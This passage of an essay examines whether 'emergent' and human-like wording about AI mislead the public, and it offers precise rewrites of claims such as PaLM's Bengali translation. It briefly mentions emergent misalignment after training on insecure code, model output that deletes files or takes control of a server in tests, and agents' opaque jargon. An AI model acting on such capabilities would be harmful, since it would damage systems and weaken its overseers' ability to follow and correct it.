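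When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the one with the human-like pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51% of the time. When they judged which product would work better for users in general, they also chose it 51% of the time. Neither result differs reliably from an even split.

Some products did show a difference. In the first round, people chose the human-like pitch 57% of the time for recommendation systems and 56% for personal assistants, but only 43% for drones. The pitches for the first two used words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", which suggested that these words might increase trust. In the second round, Inie and colleagues swapped the kinds of wording between products. Words for thinking now made no clear difference for a tutoring app or a shopping app. Personal assistants still did better with a human-like pitch, although the pitch now presented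 them as independent agents that collect or monitor things. The preference seems to have depended more on the product than on the kind of wording.

Inie and colleagues also found a link between age and preference, but it was clear only among people aged 61 to 65. They ran so many comparisons that a few would probably look significant by chance, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Computer knowledge made no detectable difference, although one might have expected people with the least knowledge to be the most easily swayed.

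The study compared products so different that changing a few verbs was unlikely to affect which one participants chose. One participant chose a self-driving lorry over a self-driving passenger vehicle because "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". Others distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage.

The comments also show people forming beliefs from very little text. One person expected a skin-diagnosis app to make fewer mistakes because it compares photographs. Inie and colleagues can't say whether the wording changed people's guesses about how well a system would work, because they measured only trust. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot taught itself chemistry might trust it more, less or as much as before.

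### What people say without prompting

If lay readers tended to think of AI as magical or alive, this should show when they describe it in their own words. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, with samples that matched the national population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had about 11,790. They sorted most of these into twenty groups, partly with software and partly by hand. Adding up the groups of a similar kind gives a rough picture:

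| Kind of comparison | Groups included | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Devices and sources of information | Tool, search engine, computer, library | 32% |
| People | Assistant, child, teacher, friend, thief | 17% |
| Brain | Brain | 10% |
| Robot | Robot | 8% |
| Supernatural beings | Genie or wizard, god, folklore character | 6% |
| Other living things | Animal, plant or ecosystem | 4% |
| Other comparisons | Mirror, synthesizer, unexplored realm, force shaping the future | 14% |
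| None of the twenty groups | | 10% |

When asked how AI works, Americans compared it to devices and sources of information far more often than to anything supernatural. About one answer in sixteen made a supernatural comparison, and about one in twenty-seven compared AI to an animal, a plant or an ecosystem. One person wrote that AI was "a computer predicting the next word" with no understanding, which is close to how a specialist might put it.

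Even the supernatural answers don't always express a belief that AI is mysterious. One participant chose a genie because it "can create positive and negative things", which is about AI's consequences rather than how it works. Asking for a metaphor also encourages colourful answers, so the figures might overstate how many people think of AI this way. They might also understate it, since someone who writes "a tool" may still believe that the tool improves itself.

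The share of human-like answers rose by 34% over the period. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a pronoun such as "he" fitted each answer better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. Comparisons with gods also became more common, but comparisons with genies, folklore characters, animals or plants showed no clear trend. ChatGPT was spreading quickly in those months, and people may have begun comparing AI to assistants and teachers because they were using it in those roles. The study can't separate that from the influence of anything they read.

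People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. This is only a correlation, and participants gave their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, so the metaphor could have influenced their answers. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and the twenty groups of metaphors added only 3%.

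Members of the public have had few chances to read a better description. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 21,000 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, published in the two years after ChatGPT's release. They rarely found an explanation of how these models generate text. People who had read widely about medical chatbots might therefore still not know that the chatbots' abilities came from training on a large collection of text, whether or not they had seen the word "emergent".

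### Knowing less, and finding AI magical

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), a marketing study by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, offers more direct evidence about magic. It links knowing less about AI to being more receptive to it, both in comparisons between countries and in six further studies. People in four surveys had expected the opposite.

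People who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their greater willingness to use it did not come from thinking it more capable or more ethical. For tasks that don't seem to require human qualities, the pattern weakened or disappeared, as would be expected if awe causes the willingness.

This supports the idea that mystery can help sell AI, but the mystery needn't come from anyone's choice of words. A person who doesn't know how a chatbot works may find it magical just from watching it write a poem. If so, readers would still feel most of the awe if "emergent" were removed from an announcement. The word could still strengthen the impression, or make it seem more respectable to readers who would dismiss "magical".

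The study also complicates the question of whether readers are misled. Whether someone feels awe at a program or finds it dull doesn't show whether they overestimate what it can do, so a researcher who wants to know if readers have false beliefs has to ask about those beliefs.

### Looking for a leader

Research on science education suggests that people misunderstand emergent processes even when nobody uses the word "emergent". In the early 1990s, while designing software to help students explore such processes, Mitchel Resnick and Uri Wilensky described what they called the centralised mindset, people's tendency to assume that somebody or something is in charge of a pattern they see. For example, people suppose that a flock of birds follows a leader, or that a traffic jam must have an accident at the front.

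Resnick gives several examples in his 1994 book *Turtles, Termites, and Traffic Jams*. Two secondary-school students who were simulating traffic began by adding a police radar trap, because they thought something like that had to cause a jam. When they removed the trap, jams still formed. Experts can make the same mistake. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once saw simulated creatures on Resnick's screen gathering around green blobs and assumed that the blobs were food. The creatures were producing the green chemical themselves, and each one was moving toward wherever there was more of it.

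Michelene Chi, a psychologist who studies how people learn science, reached a related conclusion in a 2005 paper, *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*. A drop of dye spreads through water because its molecules move at random, but students often say the molecules move toward clear water because they want more room. Chi argues that the students are treating diffusion as the kind of process in which one identifiable thing causes the next, like the heart pumping blood around the body. She thinks correcting details doesn't help much, because the students have the wrong kind of process in mind. In 2006 James Slotta and Chi reported that students who first had a lesson on processes that no single part directs were better at explaining electric current.

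These findings apply only partly to AI. A language model's calculations resemble Chi's diffusing dye in that no single unit directs the others. But people control the training and may deliberately reward the ability in question. So a newspaper reader who asks who was responsible for a chatbot's abilities is asking a good question, unlike a student who mistakenly looks for the leader of a flock.

Readers who assume that somebody is behind every orderly result may give credit to the machine itself. If an article says that no programmer gave a model its skill in chemistry, and doesn't mention the training data or the company that collected it, these readers have no other candidate. Senator Murphy's claim that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" gives the machine credit in this way. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it with texts about AI, and most of the research on learners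 concerns students working on science problems.

If this is right, the word "emergent" matters less than what the rest of the sentence leaves out. "Surprisingly" or "no one programmed it to do this" would create the same gap.

### Opinions, trust and false beliefs

The complaint that wording misleads the public combines several claims. Hou and colleagues tested whether human-like language changes people's opinions of AI and found little sign of this after a single session. Inie and colleagues tested whether it makes people trust a product more and found no overall effect. These experiments don't support telling legislators that human-like descriptions are already known to distort public opinion.

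A third claim is that certain words give readers false beliefs about what happened, for example that a model learned Bengali without seeing any. Critics of "emergent" worry mainly about this, but neither experiment tested it. Hou and colleagues asked comprehension questions only to check that people had read the articles. They asked, for example, how researchers had accidentally discovered a certain behaviour (the right answer was that they had let the training run for too long), but not whether the model had decided to keep practising.

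The best-known error in the press cases, the claim about Bengali on *60 Minutes*, was also an error of fact, and it would have been just as false in technical language. This agrees with what Hou and colleagues found, since the readers whose views changed most had read different facts and arguments. "Emergent" may cause most misunderstanding before the public reads anything, when a journalist misunderstands a researcher and then writes a clear but false sentence, and an experiment on ordinary readers would not detect that.

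### What one session can't detect

Participants in these studies had already read and heard a lot about AI. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, 89% had used a chatbot, and many must have read or heard that such programs "think" and "know". Another seven or eight pages of such language may add very little, and readers of the plain version still remembered some of what they had heard before. This kind of experiment measures the effect of one more article, which could be tiny even if years of articles have had a large effect. Showing an accumulated effect would take other evidence, such as a study that follows the same people for months and records what they read.

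The participants also read more carefully than most of the public. Hou and colleagues paid them, tested them on each article and dropped those who did badly. This makes sense for studying people who have taken in the text, but it excluded the people most like a reader who glances at a headline and has only those few words to go on.

Small effects are also hard to detect. If "emergent" caused one reader in fifty to believe that a machine taught itself, that would be three or four people in a group of 175, and the researchers would probably not notice. The same rate would amount to 100,000 people in a television audience of five million. Such an effect may not exist, but studies of this size can't rule it out.

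Neither study asked people to pass on what they had read, and in the press cases the story often changed at that point. A reader may understand an article and still tell a friend a few days later that an AI has taught itself chemistry.

Testing directly whether the word "emergent" misleads lay readers would not be difficult. Researchers could describe the same ability to four groups of people as "emergent", as something the developers had not specifically trained for, as something smaller models could not do, or with no comment at all. They could then ask whether the training data had included relevant material, whether the developers could have predicted the ability, and whether the system had done anything to acquire it. A week later they could ask the same people to describe what they had read from memory. If those who had read "emergent" were more likely to say that the system taught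 itself, that would be the first direct evidence that the word misleads. If all four groups said so equally often, replacing the word would not be enough, and the failure to explain training would be a more likely cause of the misunderstanding.

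## How to describe an unexpected capability precisely

If readers misunderstand an unexpected ability mainly because nobody tells them where it came from, replacing "emergent" with another adjective won't help them much. They need to know what the system did and how often, who had expected something else, and what related material the training included. They also need to know how smaller or earlier models did on the same test, how the testers prompted and scored the model, and what anyone knows about the mechanism. Few announcements contain all of this, but a writer can say which facts are missing.

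### Six facts, and what readers assume without them

A count of successes means little without the number of attempts. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on Firefox, but that number alone doesn't show whether the model nearly always succeeds or rarely does. Most people who read that a system "can" do something will assume it does so reliably, as they would if they read that a person can swim.

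"Unexpected" on its own suggests that experts were surprised, when perhaps only non-experts were. A good description includes who was surprised and what they had predicted, when and how. Jason Wei has argued that on some tasks a large model's score is easy to predict from models a thousand times smaller, while on others it can't be predicted even from a model half its size. Rogers and Luccioni reply that his example of easy prediction is GPT-4, whose developers knew the test in advance and had deliberately made their training predictable. Nobody had done that for the hard-to-predict tasks. Some of the difference may therefore come from how hard people had tried to forecast the results.

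Readers who are told nothing about the training data may conclude that the system taught itself, or may overrate a test score. GPT-4 got a lot of press coverage for supposedly ranking among the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but other researchers soon questioned the method and suggested that the model might have seen similar questions in training. A single clause can tell the reader whether the developer searched the data and found related text, searched and found none, did not search, or declined to answer.

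One model's score can look like a leap from zero when there is nothing to compare it with. But comparing two models can also mislead if they differ in several ways. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, Google's BERT scored 70.1% and its later model PaLM scored 95.7%. PaLM had about 1,600 times as many parameters and was trained on about 240 times as much text, so the scores alone don't show that model size caused the improvement. Rogers and Luccioni add that PaLM's training data may have included some of the test material.

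The way testers prepare a model can matter as much as which model they choose. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with a few examples in the prompt, while an earlier model, RoBERTa, averaged 84.6 after fine-tuning. These averages mainly compare two ways of using a model, so they don't show that GPT-3 was the weaker one. A report should also include the prompt, because small changes to it can change a score, and readers who try the task with a different prompt and fail may decide that the original claim was false. The report should give the model's version and the date of the test too, because companies can change the models they offer through a paid service.

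It helps to say which part of the mechanism is unknown, because otherwise readers are left to choose between "nobody understands any of it" and "it is only copying". Google knew where PaLM's Bengali came from, for example, but not how the network produced a particular sentence. This problem isn't limited to the newest systems. Rogers and Luccioni point out that researchers can't yet explain most neural networks from their weights, including a simple one that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

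### From UNDERSTAND to G0034

People who want to reform the vocabulary of AI often start from a 1976 article by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Programmers give the parts of a program mnemonics, names that help them remember what each part does. McDermott complained that AI researchers chose names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which described what they hoped the code would do. The computer runs the same instructions whatever the name, so a loop called UNDERSTAND may only match keywords. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and thought the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled by them. He proposed calling the loop something like G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

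Melanie Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers name a set of questions after the skill they hope it tests, a program beats the human score on those questions, and the press reports that computers are getting better than humans at reading. But most readers will take "reading" to mean everything they do with a book. Rogers and Luccioni notice the same problem in BIG-Bench, where some sets of questions have names that sound like whole tasks. A writer can avoid this by describing a typical question first and giving the benchmark's name afterwards, or not at all.

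McDermott's remedy for wishful mnemonics, replacing the word with a meaningless label, also works on "emergent", though "emergent" isn't quite a wishful mnemonic because it doesn't name a human skill. If the announcement called translation a G0034 ability of the model, the company would have to explain what G0034 meant, and readers need that explanation.

### "Functionality first"

In February 2026, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender took up McDermott's phrase in a *First Monday* paper subtitled "From wishful mnemonics to accurate nomenclature". They sorted wording that describes AI in human terms, drawn from scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts, into eight categories. *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises the categories and the suggested replacements.

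| Category | Example | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | image recognition | image labelling |
| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | the model struggles | leave it out |
| Communication | prompt, answer | text input, output |
| Acting on its own | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor, assistant | describe a tool that people use |
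| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

LaCroix and colleagues call the principle behind these changes "functionality first". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) explains that a writer following it says what people use the system to do, and often what goes in and what comes out. Bender and Inie would talk about "functionalities" instead of "capabilities", and about what a model is "good for" instead of "good at". "The model is good at Bengali" might become "people can use the model to turn Bengali text into English text". The second version is better because it names a task that someone could test and mentions the people using the model.

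Some of the replacements need work. "Data is used in setting model weights" no longer describes the model as hungry, but it leaves out who used the data. Bender and Inie want language that holds developers accountable, so "The company used the data to set the model's weights" would suit them better. "The model reflects bias" implies that the bias came from somewhere else, presumably the training text, which may be wrong in a particular case. "Capability" seems harmless, since engineers speak of a car's capabilities without anyone imagining that the car thinks.

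The approach also fits expected uses better than unexpected ones. Nobody uses a model for a task until someone tries it, and the developers may prefer that people not use the ability. "Good for breaking into computers" sounds like a recommendation, while "People can use this model to break into computers" follows the same principle and gives a proper warning.

Bender and Inie say that human-like wording promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. Their 2024 experiment with colleagues found no overall effect on trust, but suggested that such wording might affect different groups differently. The case for their replacements therefore rests more on accuracy than on any demonstrated effect on readers. A replacement is still worth using if it is more accurate.

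### "Nonlinear scaling phenomena"

LaCroix and colleagues have published a table of replacement terms to help researchers who speak to journalists or officials. They accept that specialists may still need the usual shorthand. The table replaces "emergence" and "emergent behaviour" with "nonlinear scaling phenomena".

The term "nonlinear scaling phenomenon" describes only behavior that depends on scale. It doesn't fit broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, which researchers have produced in small models. It also doesn't fit PaLM's Bengali, where the claim was that Google had not set translation as a task. Using the term there would add a claim about smaller models that nobody at Google seems to have made.

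"Nonlinear scaling phenomenon" is too broad even for claims about scale. "Nonlinear" means that a graph isn't a straight line, and the power law for a model's prediction penalty is a curve unless both axes are logarithmic. So the phrase also covers the steady, predictable improvement that people usually contrast with emergence. Readers can't tell from it whether smaller models failed or a forecast was wrong, and those without technical training will probably learn only that something mathematical happened. "The two smaller models got almost every sum wrong, and the largest got most of them right" is longer, but almost anyone can understand it.

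The other entries in the table vary in quality. The table replaces "agent" with "model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy", which lists parts that an engineer could check. It replaces "hallucination" with "output divergence from training distribution", but the same paper says elsewhere that a model that invents a reference is producing a likely sequence given its training distribution. A false output can also match the training text word for word, as when a model repeats a popular myth.

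LaCroix and colleagues mention four standards that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for turning an everyday concept into a scientific one: similarity to the original, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He also wanted writers to say which everyday sense they were trying to capture. This request is the most useful here because "emergent" has several technical senses, and no single replacement could be similar to all of them.

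### Four plain phrases

Plainer wording can also be false. Someone could check the claim in each of these phrases, at least with access to the developers' records.

| Phrase | What it asserts | When it would be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Not forecast" | Nobody in a named group had predicted the ability by a certain date | Someone in the group had predicted it, even in an internal memo |
| "Not a training target" | The developers didn't choose examples or rewards in order to produce the ability | Any stage of training, including fine-tuning, aimed at it |
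| "Learned from data we had not examined" | The ability came from the training data, and the developers hadn't looked at the relevant part | They had catalogued that part, or the ability came from a new prompt or tool |
| "First seen in the larger model" | Testers looked for the ability in smaller models and didn't find it | Someone had already found it in a smaller model |

"Not forecast" can mean that people predicted a low score or that they never considered the question. In the first case they were wrong about the model, but in the second they may only have lacked the time to make a prediction. "Google's staff had not tried to predict this" and "Google's staff had predicted that this would fail" are both clearer, and a company would know which is true.

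The phrase "not a training target" would suit Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, if that account is right. But a hurried reader may take it to mean that the training included nothing relevant, which is roughly the mistake *60 Minutes* made about Bengali. A statement about the data should accompany the phrase to make that mistake much less likely, as in "The training text included Bengali, but translation was not a training target."

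The third phrase sounds modest, but it would be wrong for PaLM, since Google knew the training data included Bengali. It might be right for a model that turned out to know an obscure card game. The phrase makes two claims, and a developer who hasn't examined the training data may have trouble supporting the first, that the ability came from that data.

"First seen in the larger model" is safer than "absent in smaller models" because it describes what people observed. A small model may seem to lack a capability only because the test had too few questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with GPT-3. But if nobody tested a smaller model, "first seen in the larger model" is technically true but misleading, and the writer should say that the test included only the larger model.

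### Bengali, rewritten

The claims below are rewritten at three lengths. In the technical versions, "missing" marks a fact that the paragraph's public sources don't include, though the original researchers or companies may well have it.

For a headline:

> Google says its AI, trained on some Bengali text, can translate Bengali without training aimed at translation.

For a news story:

> Google says its language model PaLM can translate Bengali, although the company trained it only to continue text. Bengali made up a tiny share of the training text, but that share would still fill at least 150 books. Google did not say how accurate the translations were or whether its staff had expected this ability.

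For a technical report:

In a televised demonstration, PaLM answered questions in Bengali and English, and a Google vice president said that it could translate Bengali after a few prompts. This account omits the model's size, the prompts and the number of attempts. Bengali made up 0.026% of about 780 billion training tokens according to one report, and 0.006% according to another. Google says that it did not train the model to translate, and that the model had seen no Bengali sentences paired with English translations, but the account doesn't describe how the company searched for such pairs. The quality of the translations is unknown because the account includes no test sentences, scoring rule, score or results for smaller models. The degree of surprise is also unknown because the account includes no dated forecast. It also doesn't explain how the network translates, and it includes no study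 of the mechanism.

The headline is only three words longer than the first sentence of the programme's post on Twitter, which made the false claim about training. It drops the mystery but keeps the part that may still interest people, that a model can translate after training that wasn't aimed at translation. It includes "Google says" because the broadcast didn't test the claim.

### The addition scores, rewritten

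For a headline:

> Largest of three AI models gets 80% of three-digit sums right, up from 8% for the next largest.

For a news story:

> A language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved four out of five three-digit addition problems. A model with 13 billion parameters solved about one in twelve, and a model with 6 billion solved about one in a hundred. The results include no models between the two largest, so they don't show whether the skill appeared suddenly or built up gradually.

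For a technical report:

> On three-digit addition, models with about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters answered about 1%, 8% and 80% of the problems correctly. The largest model is about thirteen times the size of the middle one, with no results in between. A curve that assumes smooth improvement on each symbol, fitted afterwards to the two smaller models, gives about 72% for the largest, but this estimate is very sensitive to the smallest model's score. (Missing: the number of problems, the prompt and any worked examples in it, scores with partial credit, the number of training runs at each size, any forecast that someone made beforehand, how many of the problems occur in the training text, and how each model adds.)

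None of these versions uses "suddenly" to describe the result, though the word is hard to avoid. Even *Large Language Models and Emergence*, which is sceptical of such claims, repeats that the largest model "suddenly reaches 80% accuracy" without giving the prompt or the number of problems. The new versions also don't call the result unpredicted, because that claim would need a forecast to support it.

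### The agents' "secret language", rewritten

For a headline:

> AI agents in simulated towns coin English jargon that outsiders may find hard to follow.

For a news story:

Language models acting as residents of simulated towns coined English expressions, such as "cold read" for an independent check, and picked them up from one another over sixteen days. Another language model judged that a technically trained newcomer would struggle to understand 30% to 40% of the messages from three of the groups. The company that ran the towns recorded every message and could explain many of the expressions. Its researchers say that shared jargon is not in itself evidence of concealment.

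For a technical report:

> Eighty agents in eight simulated towns exchanged messages for sixteen days. Seven towns each used models from one developer, and the eighth mixed them. Nobody instructed the agents to coin expressions, but some spread widely, and agents running on Mistral's model repeated "ledger remembers who" about 5,000 times. A language model rated 40% of messages from Gemini agents, 35% from OpenAI agents and 30% from Claude agents as unclear to a technically trained observer. Other outlets report higher shares, which may be peaks, and attribute the ratings to people. (Missing: which model gave the ratings, how often human readers agreed with it, ratings for the same models writing alone and for human colleagues' messages, any earlier forecast, whether the expressions occur in the training text, and the full transcripts.)

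The most important missing fact is probably how often a newcomer would struggle to understand messages between human colleagues. If a newcomer would struggle with a third of the emails in an ordinary engineering office, the agents' figures would seem fairly normal. If the usual share is 2%, the figures would suggest that people who supervise such agents have a problem. The phrase "secret language" leads readers to assume there is a problem before anyone has measured the share for human messages.

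### Advice for researchers who talk to journalists

In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He starts with words that specialists no longer hear as claims about minds. "Learn" goes back to a 1959 paper about programs that played draughts, and researchers have used "predict" for sorting texts since at least the 1990s. An outsider may reasonably think that a person has to understand something to predict it, and assume the same of language models, but researchers disagree about whether this is true of the models.

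Wilson recommends saying what such a word means in context, replacing it if a plainer one will do, and describing the benchmark behind a claim. He doesn't want researchers to correct every metaphor, since people talk about lamps and umbrellas as if they had minds. A researcher who hears a journalist say that a model "decided" to learn chemistry could agree that this is a natural way to talk, then explain who chose the training text and what the model did. That seems more likely to keep the conversation going than correcting the journalist's wording.

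Wilson's advice on expectations draws on the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. A British government report of 1973 found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Wilson also cites the computer scientist James Hendler, who thought researchers had contributed to the winter of the 1980s by disowning successful but unfashionable systems. Wilson therefore suggests talking about older work that became useful slowly, such as spam filters and the software that made scanned books searchable. Following this advice, someone explaining an unexpected capability would also describe the earlier models, so that one surprising result doesn't sound like a promise of another next year.

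Wilson based these recommendations on two general frameworks for communicating science, one from the US National Academies and one from an EU-funded project, and on examples from research and the news. He ran no experiment to see whether his advice helps audiences. He also wants to strengthen public support for research. That goal is usually compatible with informing people, but it could discourage a researcher from dwelling on an alarming result.

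### Advice for newsrooms

Much of the advice for newsrooms comes from academics and campaigners. Bender and Inie ask journalists to avoid verbs that present the system as the one acting, and to find clear wording even when most readers wouldn't understand the technical description. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, suggests that headline writers may be chasing views, copying the developers, or unaware that their wording is inaccurate. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that responsibility looks less clear when writers say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

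These arguments are about fairness and accuracy, and none shows that readers were better informed after a newsroom changed its wording. The Brookings argument is still persuasive for unexpected capabilities, because a writer who makes a company the subject of a sentence more or less has to find out what the company did.

LaCroix and colleagues think journalists may be justified in repeating a term that appears throughout the research literature, and they put more of the responsibility on the researchers who introduced it. But journalists can avoid the worst mistakes without settling the vocabulary. If someone at *60 Minutes* had asked "Was there any Bengali in the training data?", the answer would have exposed the false claim, whatever anyone called the ability.

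EPIC says that generative AI "does not (and cannot) feel, understand, or intend anything", which is a stronger claim than a news story needs. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether an artificial system could have some kind of mind very unlike a human one. It advises writers not to draw conclusions about a system's mind from what the system did without adequate evidence. A reporter can follow that advice and tell the full story about Bengali without taking a position on machine consciousness.

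### What precision costs

The most obvious drawback of precision is length. The headlines above are not much longer than the originals, but the technical paragraphs are, and much of the added text is a list of what has not been made public. Numbers can also put people off. Wilson cites Hudson and Franklin's observation that performance figures alienate public audiences when researchers use them to describe their work on explainable AI. "Four out of five" may be easier to understand than a row of percentages, and a short news item can leave out the smallest model's score if it keeps the warning about the gap.

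A writer who never uses the word "emergent" also makes the research harder for readers to find. The survey by Berti and colleagues covers around 100 papers, and readers will need to search for "emergent abilities" to find them. Metaphors can help researchers too. According to LaCroix and colleagues, work on how animals learn from rewards influenced a family of computer algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain the activity of dopamine cells in the brain. The connection might have been harder to notice if computer scientists had avoided words like "reward" and "learning".

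Deflationary wording can do more serious damage by making a dangerous system sound harmless. LaCroix and colleagues suggest that some failures of alignment could be called software bugs or design defects. These terms rightly place responsibility on the manufacturer, but "bug" wrongly suggests an easy fix. Bender and Inie write that AI "does not make 'mistakes'", because they think the word implies a mind. A patient who skims this could conclude that a chatbot's advice about medicines is always right.

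Describing everything a model does as "text output" also leaves out its effects. If software runs that text as commands, the output can delete files or copy a password. Words such as "delete", "copy" and "break into" describe effects, so they are accurate whether or not anything in the machine has intentions. "The model produced text resembling examples in its training data" could be true of both an essay and a working attack on a hospital's network, so the hospital couldn't tell from it whether the model had produced a working attack. A description such as "In a test, the model's commands gave it control of the server in 12 of 40 attempts" would sound less human and more alarming.

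### When to keep "emergent"

"Emergent" is the right word for reporting a claim that depends on a particular definition, as long as the writer states that definition. "Emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, meaning that the smaller models in the study scored near chance and the larger ones did not" is precise and gives readers a term to search for. A writer can define the term once in a paper and then use it freely. Rogers and Luccioni ask researchers to define other vague terms too, including "large language model".

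When an unexpected behavior already has a widely used name, it helps to describe the behavior before giving the name. A reporter could write that a model became generally hostile after training on insecure code, then add that researchers call this "emergent misalignment". Leaving out the name would make it harder for readers to connect the story with later ones on the subject.

In complexity science, "emergent" also has a meaning that none of the plain phrases convey. *Large Language Models and Emergence* would reserve the word for cases where a network succeeds at a task and has also formed new, simplified internal representations that account for the success. Suppose researchers trained a network only on lists of chess moves, then found a small set of internal quantities that tracked the position of every piece, and showed that changing those quantities changed the network's next move as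 expected for the new position. "Not forecast" would miss the point, since the researchers might have predicted the result years earlier, and "learned from data" would be true but would leave out what the network had built. The researchers could call the internal board emergent and cite these findings as evidence.
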